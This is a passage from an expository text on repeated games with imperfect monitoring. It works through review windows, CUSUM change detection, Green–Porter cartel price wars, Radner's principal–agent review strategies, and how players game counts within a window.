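Bad luck partly evens out over a longer window. Each record in the running example has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the variances of independent records add, so an honest player's count of bad records over L periods has a standard deviation of 0.3√L. If the window becomes four times as long, the expected number of bad records quadruples but the standard deviation only doubles.

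The players can therefore allow a larger number of extra bad records while tolerating a smaller share. Suppose they place the cutoff three standard deviations above the honest average:

| Window length | Honest average | Cutoff | Cutoff as a share of the window | Defections that raise the average to the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | 2 | 6 | 30% | 10 |
| **100** | 10 | 19 | 19% | about 23 |
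| **400** | 40 | 58 | 14.5% | 45 |
| **2,500** | 250 | 295 | 11.8% | about 113 |

The last column shows how much defection can go undetected because of random variation. A player can defect in about half the periods of a 20-period window before the average count reaches the cutoff. In a 2,500-period window, that share falls below 5 per cent, although the number of defections rises from 10 to more than 100.

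If the cutoff stays three standard deviations above the expected count, the false alarm rate settles near one in 700 as the window length L grows. For the rate to approach zero, the margin above the expected count must grow faster than √L. If the margin also grows more slowly than L, the tolerated share still shrinks towards the honest 10 per cent. A margin proportional to L^(3/4) meets both conditions.

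Players who would rather not calculate binomial probabilities can use Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that an honest player's share of bad records exceeds its expected value by ε or more is at most

e^(−2Lε²).

For example, suppose the players allow a share 15 percentage points above the expected 10 per cent and want at most one false alarm in 100 windows. According to the bound, 103 periods are enough. By exact calculation, a window of only 40 periods with a cutoff of ten gives a false-alarm rate of half of one per cent. The bound is cautious because it must hold for any error rate, including 50 per cent, where random variation is greatest.

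Capitaine and colleagues use a version of the bound that covers every action of every player. With N players and K actions each, the chance that any complying player fails in a window is at most 2KN × e^(−2Lε²/K²), where the tolerance ε now applies to the sum of the absolute differences between observed and agreed frequencies. With two actions, an excess of 15 points in one means a shortfall of 15 points in the other, so the sum is 0.3. For two players with two actions each and a tolerance of 0.3, a window of 149 periods keeps false alarms to at most one window in 100.

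The window length L and the tolerance ε also limit what a player can gain without failing the test. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gain per period is at most ε + 3(1 − δ^L). The second term bounds the gain from taking the most profitable actions early in the window. To keep that term below 0.1 in a window of 149 periods, players need δ of about 0.9998. That is demanding for real players, but because the bound holds for every game, it will often overstate what a particular game requires.

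### How quickly an alarm can come

A fixed window can be slow to detect defection because a player may start defecting partway through it. In the 20-period window with a cutoff of six, a player who complies for ten periods and then defects for ten averages exactly six bad records. The test often misses this defection and cannot detect it until the end of the next window.

The alternative is an alarm that can sound in any period, which statisticians study under the name quickest change detection. They look for the rule that reacts fastest to a change in the distribution of the data while keeping the average time between false alarms above a chosen level. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, Lorden in 1971 developed the first theory of this problem for the worst possible moment of change. He showed that an existing rule, CUSUM, is close to the best possible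 when false alarms are rare.

CUSUM keeps a running score. Each record changes the score by the logarithm of how much more likely that record is under defection than under cooperation. In the running example, a bad record is five times as likely under defection and adds 1.61, while a good record subtracts 0.59. The score can't fall below zero, so a long good history doesn't offset later bad records. With the alarm threshold at 6.9, the logarithm of 1,000, the alarm is triggered by five bad records in a row, or by a longer run with some good ones mixed in.

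Before a change the score tends to drift down, and after it the score tends to drift up. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) identifies the average upward step as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much information each observation gives about the difference between two distributions. For a player who begins to defect constantly, it is

0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.51.

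Lorden's result says that the smallest achievable delay is approximately

log(average time between false alarms)/information per period.

For one false alarm per 1,000 periods, the delay is 6.9/0.51, or about 14 periods. Allowing only one per 10,000 adds four to five periods. This approximation becomes accurate as false alarms become very rare.

A running score requires somebody to see the records as they arrive. In a game, unlike in quality control, this is a problem if the players see them, because they then know when the score is low enough to risk a defection. The pooling calculation avoided this by hiding the count, but its alarm came later. A trusted third party could keep the score private until the alarm sounded, which would combine a hidden count with an earlier alarm.

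### A player who chooses how much to cheat

Lorden's rule allows for a player who picks the worst moment to start deviating. *Quickest Change Detection*, a 2012 survey, shows that his measure of delay is the one that applies when an adversary watches the data and uses them to time the change. But the rule takes the size of the change as given, and a player who breaks an agreement can choose the size too.

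The CUSUM score above is tuned to constant defection. A player who defects in 40 per cent of periods produces bad records 26 per cent of the time, so the score drifts slightly down on average, as it does for an honest player, and only an unlucky run can trigger an alarm. The players could tune the score to smaller deviations, but these provide little information. Defecting in a quarter of periods yields 0.044 units of information per period, less than a tenth of what constant defection yields. Once the deviation is small, halving its size cuts the information to about a quarter.

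Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, analyse an adversary who knows the detector's target for the average time between false alarms, γ, and makes the change smaller as γ grows. The detection delay grows like log γ when the change is fixed. The adversary can raise the delay to the order of γ if the information per period shrinks at least as fast as 1/γ. An alarm then takes about as long with the adversary present as without. This holds even if the detector knows the exact size of the change.

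A player who barely cheats gains little from a long delay, so the total gain before the alarm is a more useful measure. Ramtin and colleagues express the damage per period as the information raised to a power ρ between 0 and 1. The total gain is then largest when the information is of the order of 1/γ, and this maximum grows like γ^(1 − ρ). In the running example, the gain per period is proportional to the share of periods in which the player defects, while the information is roughly proportional to the square of that share, so ρ = 1/2 and the maximum total gain grows like √γ.

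With one false alarm per 1,000 periods, the formula from Ramtin and colleagues implies that a player does best by defecting in about 8 per cent of periods, which gains about 18 units before the alarm, compared with about 14 for constant defection. With one false alarm per 100,000 periods, defecting at the best rate gains about 180 units, compared with only 23 for constant defection. When players can choose how much to cheat, making false alarms very rare therefore increases the gain from cheating by much more than Lorden's rule suggests.

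A short detection delay for constant defection therefore doesn't show that an agreement is safe. Deterrence depends on the extra risk of punishment from each additional defection, which the single-defection column of the pooling table measures directly.

### When slower reports help

Pearce and colleagues separate three timing changes that are equivalent when records are exact but have different effects in a partnership with noisy public signals. The partners play a prisoner's dilemma in which the signals give some information about whether somebody defected but don't identify who. They hold their actions fixed for a period and learn the accumulated signals at the end of a reporting interval.

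A lower interest rate, which means more patience, always increases the possibilities for cooperation. Patience lowered payoffs in the earlier grim trigger example because the players kept the same endless punishment as they became more patient, when they could have switched to a milder one. But when the interest rate is already low, shortening the period or reporting sooner always reduces what the partners can achieve.

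The damage from short periods depends on the kind of news the partners receive. Suppose their monthly payoffs are those of the running example, and their venture wins orders at random moments, averaging 0.5 a month if both cooperate and 0.1 if one defects. An order is good news, so the strongest evidence of defection is a period without orders. If the partners choose their actions and look at the results every t months, the probability of a period without orders is e^(−0.5t) if both cooperate and e^(−0.1t) if one defects. The formula for the one-period window then gives a loss per month of 1/(e^(0.4t) − 1).

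| Length of period | Chance of no orders if both cooperate | Chance of no orders if one defects | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10 months** | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| **5 months** | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| **2 months** | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| **1 month** | 0.61 | 0.90 | 2.03 |

Cooperation adds only 1 per month to each partner's payoff, so with monthly periods the partners would lose more from punishment than they could gain from the cooperation it protects, however patient they are. A month without orders is so common under cooperation that it is weak evidence that somebody defected, and weekly reviews would be worse still. The 1988 working-paper version by Pearce and colleagues emphasises that when information is reported at the end of each period, shortening the periods can destroy all incentives to cooperate, the opposite of what the folk theorem would suggest.

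Shortening the period does less harm when the signals are bad news. If complaints arrive at a rate of 0.1 a month under cooperation and 0.5 when one partner defects, a complaint remains five times as likely under defection however short the period. The loss levels off at 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 per month, and cooperation can still be sustained.

The reporting lag matters separately from the length of the period. In the orders example, if the partners can change their actions at any moment but see the total only every T months, a partner can defect briefly, which is harder to deter than a deviation that has to last the whole interval. If the partners punish only when no orders arrived, the loss is 2.5 per reporting interval, or 2.5/T per month. With ten-month reports, the monthly loss is 0.25, compared with 0.02 when actions are also fixed for ten months. But if the partners could see every order as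 it arrived, they couldn't sustain cooperation at all.

The saving from delayed reports is easiest to see by taking the pooling calculation to its extreme. Suppose a player in the running example pays a penalty only if all T records in a window are bad. An honest player fails with probability 0.1^T, and a single defection raises this to 0.5 × 0.1^(T − 1). The smallest penalty that deters one defection makes the average loss

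0.1^T/(0.4 × 0.1^(T − 1)) = 0.25.

This is the loss from judging a single record, but the player now incurs it once per window instead of once per period. No other cutoff can bring the loss per window below 0.25, because no count is stronger evidence of a defection than one in which every record is bad. Waiting T periods can therefore divide the loss per period by at most T, which leaves a minimum of 0.0125 when T is 20.

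The penalty that achieves this minimum is 2.5 × 10^19 units, so it is impractical with a 20-period window. The cutoff of six, with a loss of 0.05, comes closer to what patient players could manage. The limiting result is still important because delayed reports let sufficiently patient players bring the loss as close to zero as they like, while judging records one at a time keeps it at 0.25 however patient they are.

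The value of the delay depends on whether the players have a better use for the information. Sugaya and Wolitzky compare games in which everyone sees the signals with games in which only a mediator sees them and recommends actions. When the players can be told apart from the records, so that one player's loss can become another's gain, hiding the signals helps patient players very little. In games with finitely many actions, the shortfall from efficiency with public signals shrinks in proportion to √(1 − δ). Hiding the signals can reduce this shortfall by a factor of at most √(−log(1 − δ)), up to constants.

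Pooling makes the evidence more accurate but requires larger rewards and punishments. Large adjustments are harder to make by transferring payoff between players, so the players have to destroy more of it. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the two effects almost cancel. The large gains found by Pearce and colleagues come from a setting where players can't make such transfers, because nobody knows whose payoff should fall.

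This comparison applies as δ approaches 1. Sugaya and Wolitzky earlier found large benefits from hiding information in some games with less patient players. The comparison also assumes that players with separate records will use them to transfer payoff. If they can only punish by destroying payoff, as in the pooling table, waiting for a longer count remains the main way to reduce the payoff lost to false alarms.

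## Choosing the punishment and assembling a complete review strategy

The penalty P for failing a test has so far been just a number. The players could impose it by defecting forever, but with noisy records they will sooner or later carry out that threat even if nobody cheats. At δ = 0.99, grim trigger left each player in the running example with a payoff of only 1.09. A temporary punishment lets the players return to cooperation after a false alarm, and it needs to last only long enough to make defection unprofitable.

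### Punishing for a fixed number of periods

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) applied this idea to cartels. Several firms sell the same product and agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm sees its own output and the market price, but not the other firms' output. Demand varies randomly and no firm observes it directly, so a low price may mean that a firm overproduced or just that demand was low.

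The firms agree on a trigger price. While the market price stays at or above it, each firm keeps to its restricted output. If the price falls below it, all of them switch to their outputs in the one-period equilibrium, which economists call Cournot outputs. They compete like this for T periods, whatever the price does in the meantime, and then restrict output again. (Green and Porter's own T is larger by one, because they count from the period of the low price.)

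The running example works the same way if a bad record replaces the low price and mutual defection replaces Cournot competition. Suppose again that only one player's record counts and that the players judge it every period. Let α be the chance of a false alarm, here 0.1. After a bad record, both players defect for T periods and get 1 in each, then start again with the value v. So

v = (1 − δ) × 2 + δ[(1 − α)v + α((1 − δ^T) × 1 + δ^T × v)].

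Subtracting 1 from both sides and collecting the terms in v − 1 gives

v − 1 = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + αδ(1 − δ^T)).

The left side is what the agreement adds to the payoff from permanent defection. It falls as T grows, and when the punishment never ends, the formula becomes the earlier one for grim trigger. Green and Porter derive the same expression for a firm in a cartel. The firm's value is what it would earn under permanent competition plus the one-period gain from colluding, discounted to allow for the price wars.

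The punishment also has to deter. Defecting gains (1 − δ) × 1 today and raises the chance of punishment from 0.1 to 0.5. Each punishment postpones the return to cooperation by T periods, which costs (1 − δ^T)(v − 1). Defection is therefore unprofitable if

0.4 × δ(1 − δ^T)(v − 1) ≥ 1 − δ.

Putting in the formula for v − 1 turns this into

0.3 × δ(1 − δ^T) ≥ 1 − δ.

The 0.4 shrinks to 0.3 because false alarms lower the value of cooperation, so the player has less to lose.

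At δ = 0.9 the right side is 0.1. The left side is 0.093 with four periods of punishment and 0.111 with five, so five is the shortest punishment that works. It gives v ≈ 1.73, compared with 1.53 under grim trigger. A punishment of ten periods would also deter, but it would lower v to 1.63.

| Discount factor | Shortest sufficient punishment | v with that punishment | v with permanent punishment |
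|---|---|---|---|
| **0.80** | 9 periods | 1.74 | 1.71 |
| **0.90** | 5 periods | 1.73 | 1.53 |
| **0.95** | 4 periods | 1.74 | 1.34 |
| **0.99** | 4 periods | 1.72 | 1.09 |

Patient players can now sustain the agreement, but the payoff stays just below 1.75, the limit for a single record judged every period. If either player's bad record can start the punishment, the punishment has to last 11 periods at δ = 0.9, and each player gets only 1.46.

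v falls slightly short of 1.75 because T must be a whole number. At δ = 0.9, a punishment of about 4.4 periods would be enough. Wolitzky describes a "tolerant grim trigger" that closes the gap with a lottery that all players can see. After a bad record, they defect forever with some probability and otherwise carry on cooperating. In the running example that probability is 0.37 at δ = 0.9 and 0.034 at δ = 0.99, and v is exactly 1.75 in both cases. Apart from rounding, the lottery and the fixed-length punishment are equally severe, since each removes the same share of the future gains from cooperation on average.

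The players ignore the records during a punishment so that the monitored player has no reason to cooperate then. If they returned to cooperation as soon as a good record appeared, the monitored player could cooperate to try to end the punishment sooner. In the running example, defecting gains 1 and makes a good record less likely by 0.4 in either phase. If the prospect of a good record is enough to make the player cooperate before the punishment, it is also enough during it, so at best the player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting in both phases.

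*Repeated Games II* (Levin 2006) gives a noisy prisoner's dilemma in which a rule of this kind does work. The players cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. The rule works only if defecting lowers the chance of a good signal more when the other player cooperates than when the other player defects. For some signal probabilities, it also fails with very patient players, who would rather cooperate alone for a while to end the punishment.

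### Price wars that nobody caused

In Green and Porter's equilibrium, no firm ever cheats. Every firm knows the others have no reason to, so after a low price they all know that demand was weak. They still start a price war, because if they ignored low prices, overproducing would carry no penalty and each firm would want to overproduce in normal times. During the price war, the firms produce Cournot outputs, which are best replies to one another, so no firm can gain by changing its output on its own.

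Some cartels would not need price wars. If firms have divided a market by territory, for example, each can see at once when another enters its area. Green and Porter's account therefore depends on four conditions:

- The industry is stable enough for the firms to know what to expect from each other.
- Output is the only thing that firms choose, so they have no way to punish one suspect and spare the rest.
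- Apart from each firm's own production, all information is public, which lets the firms agree on when a price war starts and ends.
- The public information is an imperfect guide to what the firms did.

The second condition puts the cartel in the position of players who see only a group total. A price war lowers everybody's profits.

Green and Porter illustrate how often price wars might happen with a hypothetical trade association that publishes prices every week. If the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger in a normal week and each price war lasts ten weeks, the firms collude for 40 weeks on average between wars, so a war starts about once a year.

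In Green and Porter's model, sudden price collapses followed by recoveries are how a successful cartel holds together. Economists had usually read this pattern as the breakdown of a cartel or an attack on a new competitor, and some argued that governments didn't need to intervene because the market was already defeating the collusion. The pattern alone doesn't prove collusion, however, because the model applies only to industries that meet the four conditions.

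### Asking for less cooperation

A cartel has to choose the trigger price and the length of a price war together. According to Levin, a lower trigger makes price wars rarer but gives firms more reason to cheat, while longer price wars deter cheating but waste more profit.

The firms can also adjust how much they agree to produce. *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies* (Porter, 1981) shows that if they set the trigger price and the length of price wars optimally, they should generally produce more than the output that would maximize their joint profit in a single period. They give up some profit in normal times but need fewer or shorter price wars.

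To see why this is worthwhile, suppose two firms have no costs and sell at an average price of 12 minus their total output.

| Output of each firm | Average profit of each firm | Most a firm can gain by overproducing for one period |
|---|---|---|
| **3 (highest joint profit)** | 18 | 2.25 |
| **3.2** | 17.92 | 1.44 |
| **4 (Cournot)** | 16 | 0 |

Raising each firm's output from 3 to 3.2 costs it less than half of one per cent of its profit but cuts the temptation to overproduce by more than a third. Near the peak of joint profit, a small increase in output barely lowers the total but immediately reduces the temptation. Producing slightly more than the output that maximizes joint profit is therefore worthwhile whenever price wars are costly.

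Porter also found that the best total output never falls as the number of firms or the variance of demand rises. With very many firms, it reaches the Cournot level, where the firms no longer collude.

Players in the prisoner's dilemma have only two actions, so they can't cooperate slightly less in a given period. In games with finer choices, the target is part of the design, along with the tolerance and the punishment.

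### Moving only between the best and the worst

Green, Porter and Levin's trigger strategies all have a simple form. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) shows that among equilibria in which all firms always behave alike, there is an optimal one that is also simple. It uses only two quantities and divides the possible prices into two sets. Among these equilibria, the firms can't do better by starting with a mild price war and making it harsher after further low prices, or by varying their output according to everything that has happened.

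They analyze payoffs before strategies. Each public record leads to a continuation payoff, and a good equilibrium needs lower continuation payoffs after suspicious records. Suppose the best symmetric equilibrium is worth 1.75 to each player, the worst is worth 1, and the plan gives each player 1.47 after a bad record. The players can get the same average by drawing lots between the best and worst equilibria, with probabilities of about 0.63 and 0.37. Since players care about averages, this changes neither their payoffs nor their incentives. The tolerant grim trigger uses this lottery at δ = 0.9, which is why no other symmetric plan does better in the running example.

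Economists call this the bang-bang property because play jumps between extremes. Firms that observe a price may not need a lottery. Wolitzky explains that if the signal can take a continuous range of values, firms can use it to randomize, since they can divide the range as finely as they like. If only a few signals are possible, they need a separate lottery or a punishment of suitable length.

The worst equilibrium matters as much as the best. Green and Porter use Cournot competition as the punishment, but the firms may be able to threaten something worse if every firm has a reason to take part. A harsher threat lets the firms punish less often. Levin therefore treats finding the best and worst payoffs as a single problem, in which lowering the worst payoff can raise the best. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is already the harshest possible threat.

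Self-generation, a test from Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti's *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990), can show that a set of payoffs is attainable. A set passes if the players can deliver each payoff in it by choosing suitable actions today and continuing with payoffs from the same set, without giving anyone a reason to deviate. Every payoff in a bounded set that passes is an equilibrium payoff.

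The set containing just 1 and 1.75 passes in the running example at δ = 0.9. The players deliver 1 by defecting today and continuing with 1. They deliver 1.75 by cooperating today, continuing with 1.75 after a good record and drawing lots after a bad one:

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 1.75 + 0.1 × 1.472) = 1.75.

The same idea can be used to calculate the equilibrium payoffs of other games. One starts with a range wide enough to contain every possible payoff and removes those that the players can't deliver using continuation payoffs from that range. Repeating this with what remains shrinks the range towards the set of equilibrium payoffs.

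The 1990 paper extends the approach to asymmetric equilibria. The simplification is smaller there because two players' payoffs form an area that can have many extreme points, while symmetric payoffs lie on a line with two ends. Asymmetric equilibria are still worth considering when the records show who deviated, because the players can then transfer payoff instead of destroying it.

### A twenty-period review in the running example

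The players can combine a temporary punishment with the pooled count. Suppose δ = 0.99 and there is still one monitored player. The players count bad records over 20 periods, and nobody sees the count until the end. If there are four or fewer bad records, a new review begins. If there are five or more, both players defect for M periods before the next review.

The value at the start of a review follows from the same formula, with δ^20 in place of δ and the false alarm rate of the whole review, 0.043, in place of α:

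v − 1 = (1 − δ^20)/(1 − δ^20 + 0.043 × δ^20 × (1 − δ^M)).

The hardest deviation to deter is a single defection in the first period. It gains 0.01 on the scale of v and raises the chance of failing by only 0.032, and the punishment doesn't begin until the review is over. M must therefore satisfy

0.032 × δ^20 × (1 − δ^M)(v − 1) ≥ 0.01.

The shortest punishment that works lasts 54 periods, and v is about 1.92. With permanent punishment, it would be 1.84.

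| | Judging every record | Reviewing every 20 periods |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure** | 1 bad record | 5 or more bad records |
| **Average time between punishments** | 10 periods | about 460 periods |
| **Length of a punishment** | 4 periods | 54 periods |
| **Share of time spent punishing** | 29% | about 10% |
| **Value of the agreement** | 1.72 | 1.92 |

The review uses far longer punishments, but honest players suffer them so rarely that they spend much less time defecting.

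### Radner's principal and agent

Radner built a complete review strategy for a principal (an employer) and an agent (a worker). The agent's effort in each period is the probability that a task succeeds. The principal sees whether the task succeeded but not the effort. The principal is risk-neutral and the agent is risk-averse.

Suppose a success is worth 1 to the principal, and the agent's payoff is the square root of the pay, minus half the square of the effort.

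| | Pay | Effort | Principal's payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One-period equilibrium** | 0.33 after a success, 0 after a failure | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| **Efficient agreement** | 0.35 whatever happens | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

Both do better under the second arrangement, since a fixed wage protects the agent from bad luck. But in a single period, a fixed wage removes any reason to work, so the agent would choose an effort of 0. The principal then has to tie pay to success and accept the inefficiency.

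In a lasting relationship, the principal can pay the fixed wage and check the number of successes from time to time. Write â for the efficient effort. A review lasts R periods, and an agent who makes the efficient effort throughout averages Râ successes. The agent passes with at least

Râ − B

successes, where B is the allowed margin. After a pass, a new review begins. After a failure, both revert to the one-period equilibrium for M periods and then start again. Radner compares the procedure to a quality control chart.

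The parts of the design grow at different rates as the review gets longer:

- The margin is B = βR^ρ, where β is a positive constant and ρ lies between 1/2 and 1.
- The penalty phase is M = μR, where μ is another positive constant.

### Why false alarms vanish

Chebyshev's inequality says that the chance of a random number falling at least B away from its average is at most its variance divided by B². If the agent makes the efficient effort, the number of successes has variance Râ(1 − â), so the chance of failing a review is at most

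Râ(1 − â)/B² = â(1 − â)/(β²R^(2ρ − 1)).

As R grows, this bound falls to zero because ρ is above 1/2, and the margin per period, B/R, also falls to zero because ρ is below 1.

With â = 0.85, β = 0.5 and ρ = 3/4, the figures are as follows.

| Review length R | Margin B | Successes needed | As a share of R | Upper limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 15.8 | 69.2 | 69% | 5.1% |
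| **10,000** | 500 | 8,000 | 80% | 0.51% |
| **1,000,000** | 15,811 | 834,189 | 83% | 0.051% |

Chebyshev's inequality gives a very loose bound here. With a review of 100 periods, the actual false alarm rate is below one in a thousand. The proof needs only a bound that goes to zero.

An agent who makes the efficient effort throughout, which Radner calls the good faith strategy, is therefore nearly sure of a good payoff. Let v̂ be the agent's payoff per period under the efficient agreement and v* the payoff in the one-period equilibrium. If the agent is very patient and fails a share α of reviews, the payoff from good faith is close to

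(v̂ + αμv*)/(1 + αμ).

The penalty phase gets longer as R grows, but its average length relative to the review is αμ, which vanishes with α.

### Why the agent works almost as hard as agreed

The agent doesn't have to act in good faith and will choose whichever plan gives the highest payoff. In Radner's model, the agent also sees each result as it arrives, so the best plan can depend on the count so far. Working out that plan exactly would be complicated, so Radner instead puts a limit on what the agent can gain from any plan.

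Let φ be the chance that the agent fails a review under the chosen plan. In the reviews that the agent passes, the number of successes falls at most B short of Râ. In the others, it can't fall short by more than Râ. The average shortfall is therefore at most

(1 − φ)B + φRâ.

The marginal burden of effort rises with effort, so each expected success the agent gives up saves at most K, the marginal burden at the efficient effort. An agent who always passes saves at most KB over a review, or KB/R per period, which goes to zero as the review gets longer.

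What remains is the possibility of shirking heavily and accepting failure. That saves at most KRâ in a review. The penalty phase then costs a very patient agent μR(v̂ − v*). Both grow in proportion to R, so if

μ(v̂ − v*) > Kâ,

failing costs more than it could save, whatever the length of the review. In the example this requires μ to be above about 12. The agreement improves the agent's payoff by only 0.06 per period, so losing it for a short time would be a weak threat.

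The best plan must yield at least as much as good faith, which yields nearly v̂. A plan that often fails can't do that, because each failure loses the agent more than it saves, and the gain of KB/R is too small to make up the difference. The best plan therefore rarely fails when reviews are long. The average shortfall per period is then also small, so the agent's average effort is close to â and the principal gets nearly the full benefit of the efficient agreement.

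With μ = 24 and a review of a million periods, these limits imply that a very patient agent fails at most 2 per cent of reviews and averages an effort of at least 0.81 during them. These numbers reflect cautious bounds, and shorter reviews would do better than the proof guarantees.

The argument uses only the total number of successes, so it holds however the agent spreads the effort over the review. An agent who is lucky early can work less later and still pass. This benefits the agent but hurts the principal, so only the rare penalty phases hurt both.

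### Keeping the principal from stopping early

The principal could also be tempted to break the agreement. Once the agent has enough successes to pass, the principal may expect little effort for the rest of the review and prefer to stop paying the fixed wage.

Radner uses a threat by the agent to deter the principal from departing from the agreed wage. If the principal departs, then for the rest of the review and for M′ periods after it, the agent considers only the current period's payoff. During that time, the principal can do no better than the one-period equilibrium.

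To find how long M′ must be, Radner assumes the worst about continuing. Every remaining task in the review fails, so the principal pays the wage ŵ each period for nothing, and a penalty phase of M periods follows. Let u* be the principal's payoff in the one-period equilibrium and u the payoff from the review strategies. For a very patient principal, even this is better than stopping at the start of the review if

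(M′ − M)(u − u*) > R(ŵ + u*).

Under the same assumption, stopping later is less tempting because fewer bad periods are left to avoid. In the example, with u close to its efficient level, M′ must exceed M by a little more than six times the length of the review.

This second punishment can be as long as necessary without lowering expected payoffs, because the agent sees the wage directly and an honest principal never triggers it. The agent's penalty phase, by contrast, sometimes follows bad luck, so it lowers them. If the principal could sign a binding contract to follow the review strategy, the threat against stopping would be unnecessary.

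### What the two theorems establish

The first theorem in Radner's two-part result gives conditions for the strategies to be an equilibrium. The review must be long enough and the agent patient enough for the principal to prefer the reviews to the one-period equilibrium. The principal must also be sufficiently patient, and M′ must be long enough to prevent early stopping. The agent's strategy is a best reply by definition, so most of the proof concerns the principal.

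By the second theorem, the equilibrium can also be nearly efficient. For any small ε > 0, there is a review length and a minimum discount factor for each player such that, if M′ is long enough, the strategies are an equilibrium, both players get within ε of their efficient payoffs, and the agent fails a review with probability at most ε. The two players need not be equally patient.

The order of the choices matters in Radner's proof. He first fixes a review length long enough to make false alarms rare and the margin per period small. He then requires discount factors close enough to 1 that delays within a review and its penalty phase matter little. Lengthening the review without making the players more patient would eventually weaken the incentives, as it did for the exact count.

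The threats are credible because each player is making a best reply to the other during a penalty phase. Radner extends the result to outcomes more varied than success and failure, to a risk-averse principal, and to an agent who learns something about current conditions before choosing an effort. But the random conditions must be independent across periods. If the agent knew something at the outset that affected payoffs throughout the relationship, the proof would not work in general.

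Radner also doubts that these strategies are the best available at a given level of patience, partly because the agent has no reason to work once the quota is met.

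## Stopping players from gaming the count inside a window

The penalty of 31.3 units is sufficient if nobody sees the count before the window closes. Often the players can see it. Radner's agent does, and salespeople know how far they are from this quarter's target. Au and Kawai (2015), in *Optimality of Quota Contract*, give the example of an agent who times deals or earnings reports to reach a target. They argue that an employer who cannot commit to a contract may even benefit from this gaming. In an agreement to cooperate, though, it undermines the test.

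### Coasting and giving up

In the 20-period window where five bad records mean failure, an honest player has a clean record after 16 periods in 18.5 per cent of windows (0.9^16). The last four periods can then add at most four bad records, so the player can defect in all of them without risk of failing, and no penalty for failing, however large, can prevent this.

A player doesn't have to wait until failure is impossible. Defecting gains 1 and makes a bad record more likely by 0.4, so it pays whenever one more bad record would lower the value of the rest of the window by less than 2.5. Working backwards from the last period, without discounting, gives the best plan against a penalty of 31.3:

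| Bad records so far | When the player should defect |
|---|---|
| **0** | From period 11 on |
| **1** | From period 14 on |
| **2** | From period 17 on |
| **3** | Only in period 20 |
| **4** | Up to period 8 |
| **5 or more** | Always |

The last two rows describe a player who gives up. A player with four bad records after seven periods would still fail three times in four even by cooperating for the rest of the window, so they have little to lose by defecting. After the fifth bad record they have nothing to lose, and they defect until the window closes. Radner points out the same problem in his own reviews, where the agent stops working once even a success in every remaining period would leave the total below the quota.

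A player who follows this plan defects four times per window on average but fails only 5.8 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent for an honest player. Each defection lowers the pair's total payoff by 1. With the penalties included, the loss is 0.29 per period, more than the 0.25 lost by judging every record separately. Pooling the records this way therefore gains players nothing if they can watch the count.

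### Spending an allowance early

Some agreements permit a certain number of defections, such as five in each 20-period window. Suppose the count is exact and the partner expects one defection every fourth period. At δ = 0.95, five defections on that schedule are worth 2.97 units at the start of the window, while five in a row at the beginning are worth 4.52. The count is five either way, but the partner, who loses 2 each time, bears the losses sooner when the defections come first.

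*Discounted quotas* (Frankel, 2016) studies contracts that fix the expected discounted number of times an agent takes each action. With a discounted allowance of 2.97, a player who started defecting immediately could defect only about three times. But someone must know when each defection happened, and a total for the window doesn't show that.

Players may also know privately that some moments are better than others. *Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection* (Escobar and Llanes, 2016) describes two colluding firms that are usually equally efficient. Occasionally firm 1 has much lower costs, and the cartel would then earn most if firm 1 supplied the whole market. Only firm 1 knows when this happens, and the firms can't talk. If firm 2 accepted every price cut, firm 1 would undercut even when their costs were equal. In the paper's equilibrium, firm 2 therefore forgives price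 cuts but counts them, taking into account what it believed about firm 1's costs at the time, and punishes a pattern that looks like abuse.

Escobar and Llanes apply the same model to the informal truces of the First World War. Soldiers in the trenches couldn't tell whether the other side had attacked opportunistically or on its commanders' orders. Some evidence suggests that they counted the attacks.

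### Two correct counts and a broken agreement

A limit on the number of defections can fail completely when the agreement depends on who acts when. Suppose two farmers share an irrigation channel for 20 days and agree to draw water on alternate days. The water is worth 6 on each of the ten dry days and 2 on each of the ten mild days, and each farmer's turns include five dry days and five mild ones. If both draw on the same day, each gets half the value. A meter shows only how many days each farmer drew water.

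Farmer 2 breaks the agreement by drawing on all ten dry days and on none of the mild ones.

| | Days farmer 1 draws | Days farmer 2 draws | Farmer 1's payoff | Farmer 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both take turns** | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| **Farmer 2 picks the dry days** | 10 | 10 | 25 | 45 |

Both frequencies stay at exactly one half, so no tolerance is narrow enough to detect the manipulation. Farmer 2 gains 5 and farmer 1 loses 15, partly because nobody uses the water on five mild days. A longer window would not help, because the same pattern would repeat within it.

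Counting the days on which both farmers drew would show that somebody broke the agreement, since there should be none and there are five. But the count would be the same if farmer 1 had picked the dry days. To identify the culprit, the farmers need separate counts for odd and even days, which would show that farmer 2 drew on only half of farmer 2's own days.

### Why free timing can be efficient

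In other settings, economists deliberately give people a fixed number of uses and let them choose the timing. The standard reference is Jackson and Sonnenschein's *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005, published in *Econometrica* in 2007). In one of their examples, two voters choose between options a and b. Each voter may favour either option, strongly or weakly, and all four possibilities are equally likely. In a quarter of decisions, the voters favour different options and only one of them cares strongly. That voter should win, but if the voters simply state how much they care, both will always claim to care strongly. Ordinary voting with a coin toss for ties lets the weaker preference win in half of these cases.

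Now suppose the voters face 20 such decisions, and each must report every one of the four preferences exactly five times. A voter who claims to care strongly about one issue has one fewer strong claim for the others, so voters do best to save these claims for the issues they do care strongly about. In a quota mechanism like this one, a player must report each type of private information as often as it is expected to occur.

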